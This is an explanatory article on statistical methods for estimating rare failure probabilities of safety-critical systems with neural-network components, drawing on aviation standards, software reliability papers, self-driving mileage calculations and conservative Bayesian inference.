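# Estimating the probability of rare failures and attacks in safety-critical AI

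## What a failure probability means for an AI component

For decades, safety engineers have estimated how often equipment such as aircraft systems and nuclear protection systems will fail, so that they can decide whether to put it into use, what protection to add and when to withdraw it. Some safety-critical systems now contain a *learned component*, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The worst failures of such a component, and successful attacks on it, may be so rare that nobody has seen one yet. In that case, engineers have to estimate their probability from indirect evidence.

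Suppose a driving system uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, and the probability that the network misses a pedestrian, with a fatal result, is one in ten million per encounter. This means that, over a very large number of encounters, about one in ten million would end that way. The probability is well defined only if somebody has specified what counts as an encounter and as a miss, which version of the network is running, and where and when the cars drive. The share of images with a missed pedestrian can be far larger than the share of encounters that end in a death. A camera delivers many images a second, so a network that overlooks a person in one image may find the same person in the next, and a radar may trigger the brakes even if the network doesn't.

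The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. It suits equipment that waits for an emergency. For equipment in continuous use, engineers prefer a *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour, mile or query. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) treat every mile that an autonomous vehicle drives as an independent trial with the same small chance of a fatal accident. They accept that this only approximates real traffic. They give 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, or one in ten billion, as an example of the probability such vehicles might have to achieve. These measures cover only likelihood, whereas risk, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define it in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, combines the likelihood of an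 event with the severity of its outcome.

In the definition of the pfd, "randomly chosen" means drawn from the *operational profile*, the distribution of situations or inputs that a system meets in real use. The pfd can depend heavily on this profile. For example, a hypothetical network misses one pedestrian in 100 on rainy nights and one in 100,000 at all other times. In a city where rainy nights account for 1% of encounters, its overall probability of a miss is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 9,100. In a city where they account for 10%, the same network misses about 1 in 990.

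Even someone who knew the pfd exactly could not predict when the next failure would occur. With a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. This chance variation is called *aleatory* uncertainty. In practice the assessor does not know the pfd either, and that lack of knowledge is *epistemic* uncertainty. Further testing reduces the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same terms to the data used to develop a learned component in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. There, epistemic uncertainty arises where the training data do not cover all the conditions the component has to handle, and aleatory uncertainty comes from sensor noise and wrong labels.

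### Priors, posteriors and two meanings of confidence

Bayesian statistics expresses what an assessor knows about the pfd as a probability distribution over its possible values. The assessor starts with a *prior*, the distribution before seeing the test result. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed test result given each possible value of the pfd. The assessor multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it totals one. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution after taking the test result into account.

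Suppose an assessor regards every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, which is a uniform prior, and the system then handles 1,000 randomly chosen demands without failing. If the pfd is x, the probability of that result is (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰. Because the prior is uniform, the posterior density is proportional to this probability, and normalizing it gives 1001(1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰. The mean of the posterior, 1 in 1,002, is the probability the assessor should now give to a failure on the next demand.

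This answer depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another conventional choice for people who claim to know little, puts more weight near 0 and near 1. From the same test it gives a mean of 1 in 2,002, about half the mean from the uniform prior. Had the test produced 100 failures in 100,000 demands, the two means would have differed by only about half a per cent. The uniform prior is also less neutral than it looks. Before any testing, it implies an average pfd of one half and only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, which is an odd assumption about a system that engineers consider ready to test. Zhao and colleagues warn against picking a complete prior for convenience. Doing so adds assumptions that the assessor cannot justify, and with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on them.

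The posterior also gives the probability that the pfd is below any given bound. In the example with the uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that the pfd is below 0.003. Classical statistics gives nearly the same figure. If the pfd were 0.003 or more, the chance of 1,000 demands without a failure would be at most 5%, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A classical statistician would therefore state 95% confidence that the pfd is below 0.003.

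The two figures agree here but mean different things. Classical confidence measures how hard the test is for a bad system to pass, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that this particular system is good, which depends on the prior. If an assessor starts out 90% sure that the pfd is 0.004 and 10% sure that it is 0.001, the same 1,000 demands should leave them only 69% sure that it is below 0.003. The classical confidence is still 95%. Treating the classical figure as the probability that the system meets its target assumes a prior without stating it.

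### Targets in safety engineering

The best-known numerical target comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), grades failure conditions by severity and sets a limit for each grade on a condition's average probability per flight hour. The limit is of the order of 10⁻⁵ for a "major" condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, and of the order of 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" one, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers. A "catastrophic" condition means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, and its limit is of the order of 10⁻⁹, or one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

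The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation by the British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 distinct catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. The FAA still uses the resulting value, but not as a goal for accident rates. It does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient where experience indicates that the failure can happen, and it forbids designs in which any single failure leads to catastrophe. Its definition of the external events that an analysis has to cover excludes sabotage.

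Many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems with four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the bands from its 2010 edition:

| Level | Pfd, where demands are infrequent | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
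| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Aviation and IEC 61508 treat software differently. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, and an annex lists how much failure-free operation would support each safety integrity level. Avionics developers follow DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA that assigns software a level according to the harm it could cause. RTCA warns in the standard that this level does not imply a failure rate, and that the methods available at the time for predicting software reliability did not give trustworthy results. The FAA also accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively. Instead of a failure probability for the software, it relies on *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

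Daniels and Tudor side with the aviation view. They object that statistical models assume the same chance of success every time a program runs. A program that mishandles 29 February, if somebody started it on 1 March 2016, would have completed 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. The opposing argument, which they attribute to Ladkin and Littlewood, grants that a program always fails when the same circumstances recur exactly. But nobody knows when those circumstances will arrive, so from the assessor's position the failures are random. This reply seems right as far as it goes. The leap-year fault discredits a test that samples only some of the dates on which the program will run, and a test drawn from the full operational profile would have included the missing day. What the example does show is how easily an assessor can get the profile wrong. (Tudor's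 company sells tools for mathematically verifying software, the approach that the article recommends instead.)

Their best evidence is the service record. They say that no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements correctly. In the accidents to which software did contribute, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

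### What makes learned components harder

That record is of limited help with a neural network, because it depends on requirements detailed enough to check the code against. Engineers can require a network to detect pedestrians, but they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, which is why they use a network. Touzet and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training, which fits the system's internal structure to data and leaves developers without a complete blueprint of its logic. Zhao and colleagues observe that nobody can yet prove the design correct for the core functions of autonomous vehicles. They are more hopeful about simple safety subsystems around the network, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means.

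Small changes in the input can also produce large changes in the output. In ordinary software this happens mostly at boundaries that a tester can find in the requirements, but a network's boundaries are not documented. This matters most for security, because an attacker can search for a small perturbation that makes the system decide wrongly, a threat that EASA lists as "evasion". Such an input may be so rare in normal use that it adds almost nothing to the pfd, but an attacker who has found it can present it every time. A pfd for ordinary use therefore does not estimate the probability that an attack succeeds.

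Developers retrain networks often, and each retraining can remove some failures and introduce others, so evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component as having a new, unknown failure rate that is only partly related to the old one. They do the same when a vehicle moves to another country. That case is like the rainy-city calculation, except that a real assessor does not know the miss rate for each kind of weather or which other conditions matter.

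EASA outlines a procedure for estimating how likely a learned component is to fail. The applicant lists the ways the component can fail and chooses matching performance measures. The applicant then measures the error on the data used in development, adds a margin for the expected gap between that error and the error on new data, and converts the result into a probability for each kind of failure. EASA points out that such errors are averages, which is a serious limitation when the danger comes from a few unusual conditions. It calls relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis "challenging", and at first it will not accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels for airborne systems, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The 10⁻⁹ target therefore does not yet apply to any learned component that EASA would approve under this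 guidance.

EASA's rules for AI are unfinished. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, it had not yet responded to the public comments. According to an EASA statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal bars continuous learning in safety-related systems. This keeps the component the same between approvals. ED-324, the technical standard meant to accompany such rules, is still a draft. *WG-114*, the working group preparing it at the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, aims to publish it on 31 December 2026.

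### Checking an estimate, and the evidence for making one

Anyone who gives a probability should be able to show that such probabilities tend to be right. Probabilities are *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the probabilities predict. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A season of forecasts is enough to check this, but the same check for rare failures needs an impractical amount of experience. Suppose an assessor gives each of 1,000 independent systems a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure within a year, and the true chance is 1 in 10,000. The assessor's estimate is 100 times too low, but there is still about a 90% chance that no system fails in the first year and about a 37% chance that none fails in ten years.

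Many neural networks attach a confidence score to each output, and EASA suggests that such estimates could be used to monitor the component in operation. They do not solve the assessor's problem, because a network's scores can match its accuracy over a large set of ordinary images and still be badly wrong on the few images that lead to accidents.

Assessors therefore look for other evidence in place of the failures they have not seen. Failure-free testing can bound the pfd, but the amount of testing needed grows in inverse proportion to the target. Conservative Bayesian methods add the few prior beliefs that an assessor can defend, and structured interviews with experts can supply probabilities where data are lacking. Simulators can stage dangerous traffic situations far more often than they occur on roads. With a language model, researchers can sample many answers and extrapolate from the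 most worrying ones. Systems in service build up records of accidents and near misses. Assessing attacks requires evidence about people as well as machines, because someone has to choose to attack. Fault trees, Bayesian networks and safety cases then combine such evidence into a judgement about a whole system. Touzet and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks its signatories for this general kind of risk modelling.

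## What failure-free testing alone can show

Suppose a system handles n independent, randomly chosen demands without a failure. If its pfd is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is why the 1,000 failure-free demands in the earlier example gave a bound of 0.003.

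Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety regulators require it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

Higher confidence takes more testing. At 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n, so demonstrating a pfd of 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). Engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands, after licensing, on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Testing can therefore support targets of this order if the test demands resemble real ones. A single failure during the test raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

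For equipment in continuous use, testing is measured in hours instead of demands, and T failure-free hours give an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour. Supporting the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one unit or 340 years on a thousand units at once.

The target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. This implies roughly 100 million flying hours over the fleet's service life, which is only a thirtieth of the hours needed to show that it had met the target.

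### Two papers from 1993

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what this arithmetic means for software, as did NASA researchers Butler and Finelli in the same year. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies side by side until the first failure would take 114 years. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because fault-tolerant systems are so expensive.

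Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested on them quickly. The calculation depends on the number of inputs, and a flight control system processes ten or more every second. A system that received one input a day, and could be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps with many real-time systems, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and the tester also has to check whether each answer is right.

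Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor should expect from a system that has already run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate λ, so that the probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). For an assessor who knows almost nothing, they chose a prior that is flat over all positive values of λ. Multiplying it by the likelihood, e^(−λt₀), and rescaling gives the posterior density t₀e^(−λt₀). The probability of surviving a further t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over this posterior:

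P(no failure in a further t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor can give only even odds of another 1,000. The chance of getting through the next ten hours is 99%, but the chance of lasting another million is 0.1%.

The paper acknowledges that the flat prior is unrealistic, so it also considers an assessor who already has beliefs about the system. In its example, the system must have a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, and it is tested for 1,000 hours without failure. Under one prior that just meets this requirement after the test, the system had a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test. The failure-free test therefore adds only about four percentage points. An assessor who is highly confident after such a short test must have been nearly as confident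 before it, and needs other evidence to justify that confidence.

### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

Developers normally fix the faults that testing exposes, so the intervals between failures tend to lengthen. A *reliability growth model* extrapolates this trend to estimate the latest version's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as long, the estimate was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as high.

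The returns diminish because testing soon finds the faults that cause frequent failures. In data from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the reliability growth curves of six experimental programs to their own target. Exposing the last fault that had to be removed to reach it would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

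Littlewood considers it a more serious objection for safety-critical software that the latest repair may have introduced a new fault, since the record of failures before the repair cannot rule this out. The cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the repair, which means using the rule of three again. The same objection applies at least as strongly to a retrained neural network.

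Another proposal is to build reliable software out of less reliable programs, as engineers do with hardware parts. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Suppose each of three versions fails on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 3 × 10⁻¹². Butler and Finelli calculate that at one execution a second, this amounts to about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a rate too low to test directly. If the versions do not fail independently, the rate could be anything from zero to about one failure in 100 hours.

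Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and on two of these, eight versions failed. If versions with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, there would have been only about 127 inputs where two or more versions failed, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

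Some students had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. But programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest, then each version fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000.

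Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and they did not claim that multiple versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated their experiment with AI coding agents, and its results support them. The agents used 23 language models and three programming languages, and all worked from the same specification. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometrical error, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a majority vote of three failed on 131. If failures had been independent, however,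 the average for three would have been below one. Neural networks that learn from overlapping data could plausibly share weaknesses similarly.

Testing cannot confirm that versions fail independently at the low failure rates safety-critical systems require. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no coincident failures. An assessor who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

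The remaining source of confidence is a good development process, which avionics certification relies on. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project as a trial that either met its reliability target or missed it. An assessor who starts with no knowledge of the success rate and then sees n successes in n projects should give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. Ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. Even this estimate is probably too generous, because the new project may differ from the old ones and developers seldom have the figures to show that earlier products met such demanding targets.

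In licensing Sizewell B, the assessors combined information about how the software was produced with the results of intensive testing and an unusually large analysis of the code. Littlewood reports that they agreed on a pfd of 10⁻³, although the original requirement was 10⁻⁴. The weaker claim was enough once engineers had re-examined the safety of the whole plant.

### The argument twenty years on

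Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but once a test is long enough, other doubts limit what it can show, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the *oracle*, the means of deciding if each output is correct, can be trusted. They were disappointed that so little evidence had accumulated about which development practices work, and called it "astonishing" that the engineers who depend on IEC 61508 still had no agreed view of what reliability its recommended practices justify. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe the standard's guidance on statistical testing as sparse and sometimes misleading.

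Littlewood and Strigini also objected to how others had used their work. Many authors cited them as having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, often a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They had proposed no such limit, and they thought it absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code in a reactor and to a national air traffic control system. Others had used their argument to defend DO-178B, on the grounds that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ anyway. Littlewood and Strigini still wanted the uncertainty stated as a probability, even if that probability showed how little confidence the evidence supported.

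If they had rewritten the paper, they would have put more weight on an assessor's confidence in a claim and on the chance that a program contains no faults. Good practice aims to remove every fault, so they regard following it as evidence that a program may be perfect, not as evidence of any particular failure rate. This distinction is useful for small, simple programs, but much less so for a network that recognises pedestrians, since nobody expects such a network to make no mistakes.

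### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

The rule of three applies to road vehicles with miles in place of hours. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. They would have to travel 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

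This is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a fleet much safer than human drivers would probably fail the test. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed when fatal crashes do occur. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the 100 cars. Less severe events take far fewer miles to assess. Demonstrating that the cars match the human rate would take 3.9 million injury-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million crash-free miles for reported crashes.

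Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, expect society to demand much more. They work for the driving-technology company Mobileye and propose their own mathematical safety model. They suggest a fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers, and estimate that demonstrating it would take 30 billion miles, or a billion hours at 30 miles per hour. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require three times that distance.

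All these mileages depend on the assumption that each mile is an independent sample of the driving the cars will eventually do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate its miles on empty roads. Ten million such miles would provide very little evidence about crowded junctions, even if the resulting bound looked impressive.

The calculations also assume that the car stays the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning software means counting test miles from zero again. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, raises the same problem about updates that may arrive every week. RAND's 100 cars would cover 420,000 miles in a week. If each weekly version had to start from zero, the bound on its death rate would be about 710 per 100 million miles, some 650 times the human rate.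 Starting from zero is too strict when an update changes very little, but to count the old miles, an assessor needs a justified prior belief about how closely the new version resembles the old one, which those miles do not provide.

Finally, the surroundings and the human standard of comparison have to stay the same. Koopman notes that continual changes in the environment, like updates, can make past experience a less reliable guide. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that took decades to match the old rate might by then be worse than the drivers around it. The human rate also varies greatly with conditions, and Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a favourable baseline, for example by comparing their low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving.

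## Combining tests with cautious prior beliefs

RAND's figure of 275 million miles does not account for what engineers know about a car before it drives. A Bayesian assessor can include that knowledge in the prior, but when a test produces no failures, much of the answer depends on the prior. If a car's chance of a fatal accident is x per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − x)ⁿ, or about e^(−nx). Over 100 million miles, this is 99% for a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and 99.99% for a rate of 10⁻¹², so a record without fatal accidents barely helps distinguish the two rates. Such a record is strong evidence only against rates well above one in 100 million, so how much belief the lower rates deserve depends on other evidence.

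Conventional priors fill this gap without any evidence about the car. To become 95% confident that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human one, an assessor with the uniform prior needs 275 million fatality-free miles, the same as RAND's figure. With the Jeffreys prior, the assessor needs only about 176 million, and the difference of 99 million miles comes entirely from the choice of prior.

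Zhao, Robu and colleagues avoided such priors in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) when they estimated how often an underwater robot in an unsafe state would fail catastrophically. They expected to have no such failures to count, and if one did occur, the engineers would normally redesign the robot, so the old record would no longer apply.

### The worst prior that the evidence allows

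With *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), an assessor does not have to choose a complete prior. Bishop and colleagues introduced CBI in 2011, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to road vehicles, where assessors have to expect occasional failures.

The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify. The version for vehicles uses two. The first is a confidence θ that the fatality rate is at most ε, the developers' target. The second is that the rate cannot be lower than some tiny value, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile in the example, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the driving software is perfect. Infinitely many priors are consistent with both beliefs, and each, combined with the test record, gives a posterior probability that the rate is at most p, the bound the assessor wants to claim. CBI reports the lowest of these probabilities.

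Nobody can try every prior, but Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst one has a simple form. The possible rates fall into three ranges: up to ε, between ε and p, and above p. Only the average likelihood within each range affects the answer, so a single point can stand in for any spread of belief across a range. The worst prior puts no belief in the middle range, because belief there would support the claim and the assessor's two statements do not require any. In the lowest range, it puts all the belief at ε, where it supports the claim least, because ε is the rate in that range least likely to produce a clean record. Above p, it puts all the belief immediately next to p, where it harms the claim most, because a car that only just exceeds the bound is more likely to produce a clean record than one that exceeds it by more.

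The worst prior therefore puts all its weight on two points, θ at ε and 1 − θ at p. The assessor in effect compares a car that exactly meets the goal with one that narrowly misses the bound. After n miles without a fatality, the worst-case confidence in the claim is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives, for small rates:

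n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the human fatality rate that RAND used, and ε is a hundred times lower, at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. With θ = 0.9 and c = 0.95, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.747. Dividing it by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1 the logarithm is ln 171, or 5.14, and the answer is 476 million. The same formula gives the other values in this table:

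| Confidence before testing that the goal is met (θ) | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that the cars match human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | none |

Under the worst prior, every 64 million clean miles doubles the odds in favour of the safer car. An assessor who starts at nine to one (90%) needs just over one doubling, or 69 million miles, to reach nineteen to one (95%), while one who starts at one to nine needs more than seven doublings. The 69 million miles add only five percentage points to the first assessor's confidence, so most of the final confidence was there before the test, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example.

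The formula also shows how a conventional prior can be dangerously optimistic. After 176 million miles without a failure, the Jeffreys prior yields 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers. But if the evidence before the test justified only 10% confidence that they are this safe, and no belief about how the remaining probability is spread over higher failure rates, the worst-case confidence after those miles is 43%. The difference comes from the shape of the Jeffreys prior, for which the assessor has no evidence.

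CBI is more practical where the target is less strict, as with Zhao and colleagues' example of vehicles that work on farms or industrial sites. If ε is 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and the assessor is 90% sure that the vehicle meets it, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to claim a rate of at most 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. The rule of three would require about 3,000.

### Claims tighter than the goal, and the effect of a fatality

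No amount of testing supports a claim below ε. The assessor's belief allows all of θ to sit exactly at ε, and with that prior the probability of any lower rate is zero both before and after the test. Claims slightly above ε are possible but take many miles to support, because the formula divides by p − ε. Claiming a rate 10% above the goal would take about 69 billion clean miles with θ = 0.9, compared with 25 billion by the rule of three. To support a tighter claim with less testing, the assessor has to justify a further belief about rates below ε.

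Suppose that after the fleet has driven its 69 million miles, one of the cars kills someone. The company attributes this to bad luck, changes nothing and asks to continue the test. By Zhao and colleagues' formula for one failure, the fleet would need about 1.56 billion miles in total, more than 22 times the original distance, with no further deaths to return to 95% confidence. Its observed death rate would then be about a seventeenth of that of human drivers.

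The requirement is so high because a fatality changes which prior is worst. The weight θ moves from ε to the lowest rate the assessor allows, 10⁻¹⁵. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so under this prior the death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal. The lower limit made no difference to the requirement without a fatality. With one, raising the limit to 10⁻¹² would reduce the required distance to about 920 million miles, and lowering it to zero would mean that no distance was enough.

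The result is even more extreme when there are many fatalities. With 43 deaths, and a claim that the cars' fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, the uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles and CBI with θ = 0.9 requires 79 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference as in the interest of public safety. However, the calculation allows for an assessor who thinks the cars either almost never kill anyone or are worse than the bound. Few people would believe that about a real car, and an assessor with evidence against it could add a further belief and get a less pessimistic answer.

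### Moving to a new version or a new city

An assessor who wants to count miles driven before the network was retrained or the car moved to another city also needs a belief about how the new failure rate compares with the old one. Zhao and colleagues express this belief as a confidence φ that the new rate is no higher than the old one.

When the failure rates of the old and new versions are both unknown, the worst prior puts all its weight on three points. At the first, both versions exactly meet the goal. At the second, both slightly exceed the bound. At the third, which has weight 1 − φ, the old version is almost perfect and the new one slightly exceeds the bound. Failure-free miles on the old version are evidence against the second point but not the third.

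If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the old version's 69 million miles count in full and the new version needs no testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version still has to drive about 19 million miles without a fatality. At 80%, it has to drive about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start.

This last result looks paradoxical because the assessor seems better off ignoring the old version. Zhao and colleagues reply that the two calculations use different beliefs. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the goal, but has no direct confidence in the new version, only a belief about how it compares with the old one. An assessor who can justify 90% confidence in the new version should use that figure, and would then need at most 69 million miles.

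Further driving with the old version helps only if φ is high. If φ is 99%, a record of about 93 million miles would make testing the new version unnecessary. If φ is 80%, the new version would always need at least 160 million miles of testing. That requirement starts to rise once the old version has driven more than about 360 million miles, because such a good record suggests that the old version is almost perfect, which makes it easier for the new one to be worse.

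Small doubts can accumulate when a company updates its software every week. If a car receives ten updates with little driving between them, and the assessor is 99% sure that each did no harm, the total doubt could reach 10%. With φ = 0.9 and 69 million miles driven on the old software, the tenth update would need about 117 million miles of its own. The company therefore has to keep the doubts from adding up, for example by comparing each release with a thoroughly tested version as well as with last week's.

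The same reasoning applies when the same car is used in changed surroundings. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that stays in one city but moves from autumn and winter into spring and summer. The assessor may have good reason to think the new season is no more dangerous, but the old driving record may not be representative of it. The proposed method combines the old record with a weighted record from the new season, which reduces the amount of new driving needed.

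### Conservative about which question?

A prior that gives the worst answer to one question can give an optimistic answer to another. An assessor might want the expected fatality rate, which is the posterior mean, as well as the confidence in a bound. The worst prior for the expected rate also has two points, with probability θ at ε, but the second point moves from p to wherever it raises the posterior mean most. After n clean miles, this point is at a rate slightly above 1/n.

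Suppose θ is 0.9 and the fleet has driven seven million miles without a fatality. The worst prior for the expected rate has its bad point at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 14 times the human rate. Cars that dangerous would often have killed someone within seven million miles, so the clean record is strong evidence against them. An assessor who reuses this prior would therefore calculate a 96% probability that the cars are as safe as human drivers, when the true worst case is 91%. With this prior, the fleet would pass a 95% test after a tenth of the distance that the correct calculation requires.

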